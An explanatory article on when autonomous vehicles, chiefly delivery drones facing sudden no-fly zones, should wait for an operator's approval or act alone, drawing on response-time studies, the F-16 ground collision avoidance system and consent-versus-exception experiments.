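Suppose the Chalmers decision times, with a mean of 3.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.1 seconds, follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times. Half of the answers would then arrive within 2.7 seconds, but more than a third would take longer than the mean, one in 20 longer than 9 seconds, and one in 100 longer than 15 seconds. An operator who received 200 requests a day from a fleet would take more than 15 seconds to answer about two of them.

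An operator's response that comes one second too late can put a drone inside a no-fly zone. Responding five seconds early has no added benefit over responding just in time, so fast responses cannot make up for late ones. In an average, however, fast responses offset slow ones. A new display could cut the typical response from 2.7 seconds to 2 and improve the mean without preventing any late responses. To find out whether the display had made the fleet safer, its designers would need to know how many responses still missed the deadline.

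The captains' answers were distributed similarly. They averaged 2.9 minutes for an emergency, but nine of the 47 said they needed five, and a container ship moving at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. Professor Stanton, who helped time 26 drivers in simulated motorway driving at 70 mph, says in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times and should not rely on the mean or median.

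### From the laboratory to a real shift

Most of these experiments probably underestimate how long operators would take at work, because the participants knew something was about to happen. Andersson and Othman's participants watched ten videos in each ten-minute mission, and every video ended with the vehicle stopping at a possible obstacle. They had also practised on two requests, because earlier research had found that people respond significantly faster after their first one or two. At work, an important request may be the operator's first in weeks.

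Cheng and colleagues required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the alert, so their analysis excludes failures to monitor the screen or notice an alarm. This is sensible in an experiment about taking control, but it leaves out much of the delay operators face in practice. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, problems went unnoticed for far longer on average than any takeover time measured in cars.

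The finding that 30 minutes of passive watching had little effect on performance is also weak evidence about a long shift, since even the sessions in the boredom experiments lasted four hours.

Some laboratory conditions instead make operators slower. Participants often use an unfamiliar control station, and a trained operator would find the right button sooner. General experience seems to help less than one might expect, since the navigators did no better than the gamers and the veteran captains estimated much the same times as the newer ones. Practice with the specific console and emergency might help more. Simulators can also differ from real vehicles in ways that are hard to correct for. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the drivers and situations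 also differed, so the gap does not show that simulators make people slower.

The delivery drone will reach the no-fly zone in 24 seconds. An operator who is watching it and only has to approve a detour already drawn on the screen has a fair chance of responding in time. If the operator has to take the controls and find a way round, the inland-vessel results suggest the response will often come too late. If the operator is looking at another drone when the alert arrives, even a simple approval may come too late.

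## How the vehicle decides when to stop waiting

A drone that needs approval for a detour around a no-fly zone can use its speed, its distance from the zone and how sharply it can turn to calculate how long it can safely wait. Whether it should act without approval when that time runs out depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how serious a mistake would be.

### The last safe moment

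The last safe moment is the latest time at which the vehicle can begin a manoeuvre that still avoids the danger. Suppose the edge of the new zone lies straight across the drone's path, 600 metres ahead, and the drone avoids it with a level 90-degree turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The radius of the turn is:

radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 25 m/s the radius is about 110 metres, which is also how far forward the drone travels before it flies parallel to the boundary. A 50-metre buffer allows for wind, position errors and the time it takes to roll into the turn. The drone therefore needs 160 metres and must begin turning within (600 − 160) ÷ 25 = 17.6 seconds.

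If the radio link adds two seconds in total, the operator has 15.6 seconds left to answer after seeing the alert. This is the time budget, the time between an alert and the last moment when an answer still helps.

Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 12 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, so that about two-thirds of answers take between 7 and 22 seconds. About 33 per cent of answers would then come too late, or about 66 per cent if the median were 20 seconds. These inputs are illustrative, and anyone running a real fleet would have to measure their own. The table gives the same calculation for other manoeuvres.

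| Manoeuvre | Room needed, with buffer | Must begin within | Operator must answer within | Late answers, median 12 s | Late answers, median 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at 10° bank | 411 m | 7.5 s | 5.5 s | 90% | 98% |
| Turn at 20° bank | 225 m | 15.0 s | 13.0 s | 45% | 76% |
| Turn at 30° bank | 160 m | 17.6 s | 15.6 s | 33% | 66% |
| Brake to a hover, tilted back 30° | 105 m | 19.8 s | 17.8 s | 26% | 58% |

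Braking takes half as much room as turning at the same angle, so a drone that can hover can wait about two seconds longer than one that has to turn. Slowing down early helps far more. If the drone slows to 15 m/s as soon as it receives the notice, it has about 33 seconds before it must turn, and late answers fall to about 5 per cent at the 12-second median. Eliminating the link delay would only reduce them to 26 per cent.

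### Weighing a needless diversion against an incursion

At the last safe moment the drone must decide, even though it may still be unclear whether the threat is real. The notice may have expired, or it may apply only to higher altitudes. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_d the loss from a needless diversion and C_i the loss from entering the zone.

If the drone diverts, it makes a mistake only when the threat is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_d. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × C_i. Diverting is cheaper when p × C_i is greater than (1 − p) × C_d, which rearranges to:

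act if p > C_d ÷ (C_d + C_i)

If the penalty for entering the zone is 20 times that for a needless diversion, the drone should divert whenever the threat is more than 4.8 per cent likely to be real. If the penalty is only three times as large, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The rule assigns no penalty to diverting from a real threat. If every diversion carried the penalty C_d, the threshold would be C_d ÷ C_i, which is 5 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

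The algebra is simple, but the costs are hard to set. Software can't determine how many needless diversions are as bad as one incursion, so a person has to decide. C_d also has to include any danger the diversion creates, along with battery charge and a late parcel. If the obvious detour might cross a rescue helicopter's approach, diverting could be worse than entering the edge of the zone. The drone should then also compare the expected cost of a third option, such as hovering.

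False alarms also take up the operator's time. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026), a general paper on autonomous systems, recommends setting thresholds as an explicit trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delays and human reviewers' workload. In a drone fleet, each needless diversion gives the operator something to check, which may delay the answer to the next drone. C_d should therefore be higher for a busy operator than for one with a single aircraft.

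### What waiting is worth

With a threshold as low as 4.8 per cent, the drone might as well turn immediately, except that waiting gives the operator a chance to prevent a needless diversion. Suppose the threat is 70 per cent likely to be real, C_d is 1 and C_i is 20. Turning at once has an expected cost of 0.3. If the drone waits, there is a 67 per cent chance that the operator answers in time. Assuming the operator's answer is always right, the expected cost falls to 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.1. The saving is:

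value of waiting = probability of an answer in time × (1 − p) × C_d

This is 0.2 in the example, but only if a turn after 17.6 seconds is as safe as an immediate one. If waiting made the drone even 1.4 percentage points more likely to enter a real zone, the saving would disappear.

An earlier manoeuvre can be better for several reasons. A gentle turn needs more room, so a drone with a fragile load or little spare power may have to start turning well before the operator is likely to answer. Uncertainty about position also shortens the wait, because every extra 25 metres of buffer leaves the operator one second less to respond. Nearby traffic may be about to block the side on which the drone would turn. If the system has already detected that the operator can't answer, waiting has no value, and the drone can turn early and gently.

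A drone can also act early without choosing the route itself. It can slow down, which gives the operator more time to choose and does little harm if the zone turns out not to apply.

### A last-moment rule in service: the F-16

The US Air Force has used a last-moment rule on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) projects the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval, though the pilot can override it.

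Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (*Auto GCAS*). The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). In 2018, the count was eight pilots and seven aircraft (Aviation Today, 2018). The US Navy is also going to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

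These are the manufacturer's figures, and each "save" assumes that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That assumption is easy to accept in some cases, such as that of a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to recover the aircraft as it dived, and he regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

The designers worked hard to keep the system from acting too early. Older systems only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of those systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. A needless automatic pull-up would be worse than a needless warning because it could spoil an attack run or a low-level flight.

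*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers found an acceptable moment for an automatic recovery. Test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions, pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that point. The ratings helped to identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. From these flights the developers derived a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the system has to act. It starts when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and ends when the sharpest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

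The developers measured the safety margin in seconds, while earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Skoog explains in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA flight-test slides, that time accounts for dive angle, speed and the aircraft's performance in a single number. A height of 300 metres is ample in level flight but may be too little to recover from a steep dive. The test runs began with a margin of at least four seconds and gradually reduced it to no less than 1.5. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today that 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash. If the pilot had not reacted by then, the system could treat the situation as an emergency.

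The project ranked its design principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that reflect the same priorities. The system must record every activation, and it must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This restraint means accepting some crashes, and the design goal was to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

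Flight tests suggest that the developers largely solved the nuisance problem. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the pilot flew low enough to kick up desert dirt without triggering an unwanted recovery. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes an experimental version for light aircraft that also had few nuisance activations, but its 53 flights totalled only 61.3 hours, too little to measure a rate that should be very low.

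A delivery drone can't copy this rule unchanged. A map of mountains stays accurate, but a notice about a no-fly zone may be out of date, so the drone has to estimate p. Silence also means something different. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. A fighter pilot who is still diving at that point has probably passed out or become disoriented. A drone operator who hasn't answered after 15 seconds may be helping another drone, or may have sent an answer that hasn't arrived yet. The operator's silence is therefore very little evidence of whether the zone is real or the detour is wise.

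### Fixed timers and computed deadlines

The simplest way to end the wait is a fixed timer. Operators can learn it and engineers can test it easily, but the right length depends on the situation. A 15-second timer works if the notice arrives when the drone is 600 metres from the zone. If the notice arrives at 400 metres, the drone must turn within 9.6 seconds. When the timer runs out, the drone is 25 metres from the boundary and too close to turn away.

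A notice that arrives when the drone is still 3 kilometres away causes the opposite problem. The drone could wait almost two minutes, and an operator with a median response time of 12 seconds would almost certainly answer by then. But with the 15-second timer and the two-second link delay, the drone would act without approval about 45 per cent of the time.

A computed deadline avoids both mistakes because the drone recalculates the last safe moment as it flies. But the calculation depends on good data, and the drone will wait too long if it has the boundary in the wrong place or underestimates a tailwind. The deadline also varies from one request to the next, so the control screen has to show the operator how much time is left.

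The fixed timer can still serve as a backup. A drone could act at the computed deadline, or sooner if it loses the position data it needs to calculate that deadline.

### Adjusting autonomy to the operator

A control station could also estimate whether the operator is likely to answer, using recent performance, mouse clicks, heart rate or a model of the operator's workload. If it found the operator busy with another drone, it could raise its estimate of the median response time from 12 seconds to 20. The chance of an answer in time would fall from 67 to 34 per cent, and the value of waiting by about half. An early, gentle turn might then be the better choice.

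The last safe moment would stay the same, because it depends on the drone's movement and the position of the zone. Information about the operator can justify acting before that moment but never after it, even if the system rates an answer as very likely.

Experiments offer only modest support for this kind of adjustment. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force simulations in which the software gave participants more help with analysing images when their performance across several tasks dropped. Participants did better than with a fixed level of automation, but the software increased its help more often than it reduced it, because people getting a lot of help performed too well to lose it. The benefit remained when the researchers made it easier for the level of help to drop.

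They then tested whether the timing of the changes mattered by comparing, with 24 participants, automation that responded to performance and automation that changed according to elapsed time. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. The changes themselves may have refreshed people's attention, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The software also changed levels more often in the performance-based group. These experiments adjusted help with images, which is quite different from adjusting how long a drone waits before it turns.

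Frequent adjustments may also confuse the operator. In related experiments, participants did better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people lose track of the current level when it varies. A drone that waits 15 seconds for a relaxed operator and five for a busy one would be hardest to predict when the operator is busy and has little time to work out what it is doing.

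Operators can instead choose the level of automation themselves. In one experiment, this made them slightly better at spotting changes on the screen but slightly slower at working on the images. The choice depended strongly on personality, as highly extraverted participants tended to choose management by exception, while less extraverted ones preferred to give consent. If a company let each operator choose, its drones might behave differently from one shift to the next.

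### Rules agreed before the mission

An operator can make much of the decision before take-off, when there is no deadline. For example, the operator might instruct the drone, "If a zone closes this leg, slow down and ask me. If I haven't answered by the last safe moment, turn left and hold over the reservoir." The operator can check the holding area in advance and knows what the drone will do.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a more flexible version, in which the operator calls up a named "play" and the software plans a series of automated tasks. The operator can also take more direct control and then give it back. Nineteen drone operators who tried a prototype gave it encouraging ratings. In a small experiment with another control mode, people drew a vehicle's near-term path by bending a line on the map, typically in less than a minute. That is quick for a complicated route but too slow for a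 15.6-second time budget, which is a good reason to prepare likely detours beforehand.

An advance rule is weak because the people who write it don't know what the circumstances will be when it applies. For example, it may send the vehicle to wait over a reservoir where a rescue helicopter is collecting water. The rule therefore needs a condition under which it no longer applies, such as traffic in the holding area, and an alternative action for that case.

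These methods work better together than alone. The computed deadline can determine when the drone must act, and the advance rule can determine what it does. Information about the operator can help decide whether the drone should act before the deadline. The limits on its permitted actions determine how far it may go on its own authority.

### Sharing control over a slow link

Besides waiting or taking over, the drone can combine a late command from the operator with its own knowledge of the current situation. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, designed such a system for an unmanned aircraft that meets another aircraft while its pilot's commands arrive up to ten seconds late.

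They first calculated a "wait map" using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choices under uncertainty. At each one-second step, the unmanned aircraft can wait or evade. Waiting earns a small reward, minus a penalty that grows as the predicted distance between the two aircraft shrinks. Evading earns nothing, so waiting is the better choice until the aircraft are predicted to come too close. The map gives a waiting time for each combination of positions, speeds and headings, allowing for how the other aircraft might speed up, climb or turn. Most waiting times were between 5 and 10 seconds, and the longest was 40. They were shorter when the aircraft met head-on than when one was overtaking the other.

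Each waiting time is an average over the possible paths to a dangerous encounter, so it can be too long for the fastest paths. Tabassum and Bai therefore added a separate safeguard. The onboard system takes over if the waiting time on the map is less than four seconds or if it predicts a loss of safe separation within a set period. The four-second limit reflects the link delay, because a command would probably arrive too late in a shorter time.

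When a late command arrives, the aircraft checks whether the command is still safe and, if so, carries it out. If not, it looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, perhaps a sharper one. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane of motion, so a left turn might become a right turn but not a climb. If that fails too, it accepts any safe manoeuvre.

Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 simulated encounters for each version of the system. With a variable delay, an aircraft that never waited gave control to its onboard system 87,153 times. With the wait map, this fell to 10,278, and the aircraft received about 16 per cent more pilot commands, of which it modified about 7 per cent. Across the versions that could wait, 84 per cent of modified commands kept the pilot's direction, and the rest kept the plane of motion. A fixed five-second wait performed almost as well as the map, but Tabassum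 and Bai had matched it to a delay of exactly five seconds, whereas the map coped with variable delays.

Waiting did not cause any near mid-air collisions, defined as coming within about 150 metres horizontally and 37 metres vertically. The version with the map and a variable delay had the fewest encounters in which the aircraft breached the wider safety margin, yet its estimated probability of being inside that margin was about 19 per cent higher than without waiting. Both results could be true if the aircraft breached the margin less often but for longer each time.

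Tabassum and Bai put the risk in the official category "remote", but this label deserves little weight because of how they calculated the risk. They divided the share of sampled moments when the aircraft were too close by the total hours simulated, so a longer simulation would have produced a lower figure even if the aircraft had behaved the same way. The versions can still be compared with each other because they all ran for the same number of hours.

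The pilots were also simulated, by a model that used the simulator's standard alerting software to choose manoeuvres. Real pilots might more often want a manoeuvre that the onboard system can't match, especially if they have information that it lacks.

### When a late answer conflicts with a turn

Suppose the delivery drone begins a left turn at the last safe moment and, two seconds later, receives the command "turn right". It has already turned 26 degrees and moved 48 metres closer to the boundary, which is now 112 metres away. To obey, it would have to swing back to its original heading and then turn another 90 degrees, which takes 159 metres. Even if it could reverse its bank instantly, it would end up 47 metres inside the zone.

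The drone should therefore treat a late command as a new request and test it from its current position. It should finish the left turn, report that it can't yet turn right, and offer a right-hand detour once there is room. An approval of the original detour needs the same check, because the drone may already have passed the start of that route. If every proposal carries a number and an expiry time, the drone can identify which one the operator has approved.

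If the operator answers "carry on, the zone doesn't apply to us", a drone that only tests whether the resulting path crosses a boundary will reject the command, although the operator may be right. The operator needs a way to correct the drone's information about the zone, separate from the steering command. Once the drone has accepted the correction, it can return to its route. Someone must decide beforehand whether the operator may make that correction alone.

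An F-16 pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery immediately because the pilot is in the cockpit and sees what the aircraft is doing. A remote operator who presses "cancel" is responding to a picture that is already a second old, and the command takes another second to arrive. In those two seconds, the drone flies 50 metres, which is its entire safety buffer.

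## Asking first or acting unless stopped: what experiments found

If the operator hasn't answered by the last safe moment, a drone under management by consent stays on its approved route, while a drone under management by exception flies its own detour. Researchers have compared the two arrangements in several simulations, with conflicting results. Most involved attacking targets or rescheduling missions. Only one, with robots and pedestrians, involved a decision similar to avoiding a no-fly zone.

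### Four armed drones at MIT

The MIT experiment that measured how long drones wait for an operator's attention also tested letting software fire weapons unless a person stopped it. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full results. Each participant supervised four drones that had to destroy 19 targets on schedule, once in a quieter session and once in a busier one with more changes of plan.

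Three people worked under management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless they used a veto box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. The other nine armed and fired the weapons themselves, using a text table, a plain timeline or a timeline with recommendations.

Participants could score up to 1,000 points in a session. They earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for destroying the wrong targets, flying through threat areas or returning late.

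| Measure | Result under management by exception | p-value across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Highest | 0.076 |
| Total time when any drone was waiting | Lowest | 0.018 |
| Spare attention, judged by how fast people answered questions | Similar to the text table, less than with either timeline | 0.002 |
| Wrong targets destroyed | More than with either timeline, fewer than with the text table | 0.878 |

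The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the type of support had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

Management by exception led the ranking, but in the busier session it reliably outperformed only the timeline with recommendations (p = 0.032), not the text table or the plain timeline. In the quieter session, no group reliably outperformed another.

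The wrong strikes happened when commanders withdrew a target during the mission. A red message and a sound announced each withdrawal, but participants still destroyed eight withdrawn targets, seven of them in the busier session. Each person had roughly three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the quieter one. The difference between sessions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the effect of the type of support was far from significant.

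The report's summary nevertheless emphasises that management by exception had "a greater number of catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. This is true only compared with the two timelines. The people with the text table, who fired every weapon themselves, destroyed the most withdrawn targets. A handful of strikes across four groups of three people is too little evidence to show that management by exception is more dangerous.

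The overall score also depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong strike. Management by exception scored higher even after the deductions, but a commander who considered one strike on friendly forces worse than any number of missed targets would have to judge those strikes separately from the score.

### How automation bias could cause a wrong strike

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the strikes under exception to complacency and possibly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. With the other displays, a wrong strike required a command from the operator, but under exception the software fired on its own when a drone was at its assigned target, with its weapon armed, within the scheduled time. The withdrawal message went to the operator, who had to cancel the strike or take the target out of the drone's plan. An operator who regarded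 firing as the software's job could read the message, fail to connect it with the approaching strike, and let the 30 seconds run out.

The same operators readily changed the drones' routes, which was clearly their own job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators were reluctant to interfere with arming and firing because they considered these the computer's responsibility.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. People using the text table made the most wrong strikes, even though they had no automated firing to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors to the operators' heavy workload, their habitual way of scanning the screens and the short time between a withdrawal and the scheduled strike. The short notice could also have caused mistakes under management by exception.

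The exception group also correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five. In the other eight cases, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps and, according to Mitchell and colleagues, showed that they understood the problem. Automation bias may well have caused some of the strikes, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a missed message or a lack of time.

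The Patriot missile system, which the US Army often ran at the same level of automation, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war in Iraq, killing three people.

### Results that favoured consent, or neither

In an earlier experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), participants controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people performed better and had better situation awareness under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. They did not always report a lower workload, however. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of aircraft increased.

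Ruff and colleagues returned to the question in 2004 and found no significant difference between consent and exception in performance or workload. Participants did worse with four aircraft than with two. In a follow-up with four aircraft, the researchers varied the time people had to override the software. Consent and exception still produced similar performance, but shorter time limits increased workload and worsened performance.

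The two arrangements probably came out so close because of how the participants behaved. Under exception, when the software announced what it was going to do, they consistently carried out the proposal themselves before the time ran out, treating exception as consent with a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have trusted the software's proposals or may not have evaluated them properly. The difference matters because someone who distrusts a proposal might examine it closely, while someone who clicks "accept" to clear it from the screen provides no protection against a bad one.

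Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, also found no significant difference between consent and exception. They compared pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background on an unmanned aircraft simulator, and found no significant difference between the groups either. The study counts against a large advantage for consent or exception in that task, but it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, because an experiment can miss a real difference.

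### Why the experiments disagree

The MIT result contradicts Ruff's less directly than it seems to, because the MIT experiment did not include management by consent in the usual sense. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 of the ten-level scale because they considered it too similar to the levels they tested. Cummings and Mitchell later treated the timeline with recommendations as the closest equivalent to Ruff's consent condition and noted that it produced the worst performance. But that display recommended schedule changes, while the management-by-exception software armed and fired weapons. A fair comparison would have had the same software propose the same action in both conditions and changed only what happened when the operator didn't respond.

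The reliability of the automation also matters. Under exception, both good and bad proposals take effect even if the operator is busy. Consent gives the operator a chance to catch the bad ones, but checking the good ones takes time. In one of the US Air Force simulations that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they were checking an aid that they knew made mistakes.

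Time pressure affects both arrangements. Under consent, each request needs an answer before the automation can act, so delays accumulate when several vehicles send requests at once. Under exception, work continues without an answer, but the 2004 follow-up found that a short veto window also puts pressure on operators. Porat and colleagues cite another experiment in which rapid replanning by the automation increased operators' workload and reduced the whole system's performance. The MIT simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, so its results may apply better to emergencies than to ordinary shifts.

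Adding vehicles should favour management by exception, because the operator has less time for each one. These experiments barely test that idea, since Ruff and colleagues used at most four aircraft and the MIT participants always had four. They cannot show at what fleet size management by consent becomes unworkable, or whether management by exception would still be safe at that size.

### Stepping in too early or too late

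In the simulations above, the software announced a specific action and the operator could stop it. Supervisors have a harder job when they must watch vehicles that manage themselves and decide when one needs help. Dekker and Woods argued in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) that this kind of management by exception puts people in a double bind. They can step in early, with little evidence to justify it and at the risk of disrupting vehicles that would have coped, or wait for better evidence and have to take over a worsening situation with little time left.

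Under a proposal known as free flight, airliners would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would deal only with exceptions. In one study, four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot learned the proposed rules and worked through an imagined incident. Two streams of traffic were due to cross when one aircraft, whose crew had just announced a climb, lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. Nobody knew whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

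One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Another participant objected that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but the messages would swamp a busy controller. Directing only the closest aircraft might put them in conflict with others that were still choosing their own routes. A general warning would be of little use unless they knew where the silent aircraft was going. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and the group never agreed on a plan.

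The discussion shows why the timing of an intervention affects how many aircraft it covers. Early on, the controllers didn't know which aircraft were at risk, so they would have had to restrict many of them. Later they would have known more, but would have had time to instruct only a few. Experience might not solve this problem. After a close call, controllers may start to intervene earlier, but then they can't tell whether the intervention was necessary, and they may gradually go back to waiting.

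This was an exploratory study of six people gathered around a static radar picture, with no hard time limit and no comparison with existing air traffic control. It convincingly explains how the double bind can arise, but does not establish how often it would cause accidents.

Dekker and Woods doubt that an automatic alarm would help much, because somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers it, and the alarm typically comes too early to be meaningful or too late to be useful. They would prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes urgent. The delivery drone could do this by displaying the time left before it must turn, as soon as it receives the notice.

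### When an action is urgent and reversible

The double bind is less serious if the vehicle can take a temporary safe action that the operator can change later. Suppose the delivery drone turns away from the no-fly zone while the operator is busy. When the operator returns 30 seconds later, the drone is outside the zone, and the operator can approve the detour or send the drone back to its original route. By then the operator has more information, and the drone has not moved closer to the zone during the delay.

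Cummings and Mitchell make part of this argument. They think management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, where a mistaken action is very harmful, but that high levels of automation may suit lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. Urgency also favors management by exception, because under management by consent the chance to avoid the danger may pass before the operator answers. A detour is usually reversible, but not if it takes the drone into the path of the rescue helicopter.

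The closest experimental evidence comes from ground robots. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two experiments at the University of Central Florida, one of which used robots in a scale model of an Iraqi city. When people had to detect significant objects and stop the robot themselves, they were accurate 37 per cent of the time. In two conditions where software did both tasks, accuracy was 67 and 58 per cent. The difference between those two conditions presumably reflects something other than who did the tasks. Both figures were well above the manual result, which supports letting a vehicle stop without asking.

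In the other experiment, simulated pedestrians crossed a robot's path, and participants worked with three arrangements. A fully autonomous robot chose its own response. Under consent, the robot always stopped and proposed a response, which the operator had to approve or change. Under exception, the robot carried out its chosen response unless the operator overrode it. The software chose correctly either 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

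Operators made significantly better safety decisions overall under exception than under consent or full autonomy. Under exception, they corrected some of the software's poor choices when it was unreliable. They mostly left it alone when it was reliable, and then did only slightly worse than full autonomy. Under consent, they more often replaced good choices with bad ones. They also trusted consent more than full autonomy, although consent led to poorer performance.

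The experiment still differs from the no-fly-zone case. In the consent condition, the robot had already stopped, so the comparison was about what it should do next. Sometimes the correct response was to keep going, because stopping could expose the robot to an attack. The results therefore support giving software authority over some protective decisions, but they do not show that a drone should always choose its own detour.

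A simple calculation shows how reliability and cost affect the choice for the delivery drone. With a 30-degree turn and a median response time of 12 seconds, about 67 in 100 answers arrive in time. Suppose all 100 requests concern real no-fly zones, and the operator always makes the right decision when there is time. For the 33 late answers, the two arrangements have these results:

| Share of proposed detours that are safe | Consent, if the drone continues on its route | Exception |
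|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 incursions | About 30 safe detours and 3 unsafe ones |
| 60% | 33 incursions | About 20 safe detours and 13 unsafe ones |

With 90 per cent reliability, management by exception has the lower expected harm unless an unsafe detour is more than ten times as bad as entering the zone. With 60 per cent reliability, that threshold falls to 2.5 times. An unsafe detour could be that much worse if the zone is mostly empty and the detour crosses busy airspace. If the drone can hover while it waits for consent, a late answer need not lead to an incursion, which changes the comparison.

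### Keeping an operator engaged with only a veto

The calculation assumes that the operator examines every proposal when there is time. Exception can lose much of its advantage if the operator uses the veto carelessly. If the operator lets every proposal through, ten of the 100 requests lead to unsafe detours, because the software is 90 per cent reliable. Exception would then be worse than careful consent if an unsafe detour were more than 3.3 times as bad as an incursion.

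An operator with a veto has less to do but may have to work hard to keep up with events. In the MIT experiment, the exception group answered questions about as slowly as the people using the text table. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the exception group used the time and attention it had gained to follow what the drones were doing. The group understood the current situation better than the other groups but was no better at predicting what would happen next, which an operator needs to do to judge whether a detour will cause trouble in a minute's time.

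Asking for a decision may help people feel involved. In the Chalmers experiment with an unmanned ground vehicle, Andersson and Othman found that participants felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle asked them to decide than when it drove without their input, but did not report a significantly higher mental workload. This comparison doesn't show how responsible people would feel with a veto. The sessions were also short, and a feeling of responsibility may fade during hours of uneventful monitoring.

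Asking for approval also does not ensure that the operator checks the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts and failed to stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation had misapplied an instruction.

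The trained pilots were each responsible for one aircraft and had to consent before the automation acted. An operator with five drones would probably find similar checks harder. If that operator approves a detour without examining it, the result is the same as if the automation could act unless vetoed and the operator didn't veto it, except that the records show a human decision.

The check can be easier if the display shows what the drone has taken into account. A line around the no-fly zone lets the operator quickly confirm that the detour avoids it, but doesn't show that the drone has no information about the helicopter. A note beside the line, "helicopter traffic not checked", would show the operator where human knowledge could change the decision.

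## Limiting what the vehicle may do without approval

A busy operator may approve a bad detour without checking it, or never see the request. Much of the protection therefore has to come from limits designers set before the flight.

### A short list of permitted actions

A 2024 draft of the international code for autonomous ships requires a ship that leaves its normal operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The draft also bars the navigation software from changing the voyage plan without approval. Christensen and colleagues turned these requirements into rules for a fallback manoeuvre. The manoeuvre must come from a pre-approved list, last only a short time, leave the voyage plan unchanged and let the operator take over at any moment.

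The same rules suit the delivery drone, with one addition, that the operator should be able to undo whatever the drone does.

| Limit | Possible rule for the delivery drone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved actions | Slow down, hover, or turn towards a holding area that the operator has checked | Engineers can test a few actions thoroughly |
| Short horizon | Move for at most 20 seconds, then hover | At 25 m/s, the drone stays within 500 metres of where it began the manoeuvre |
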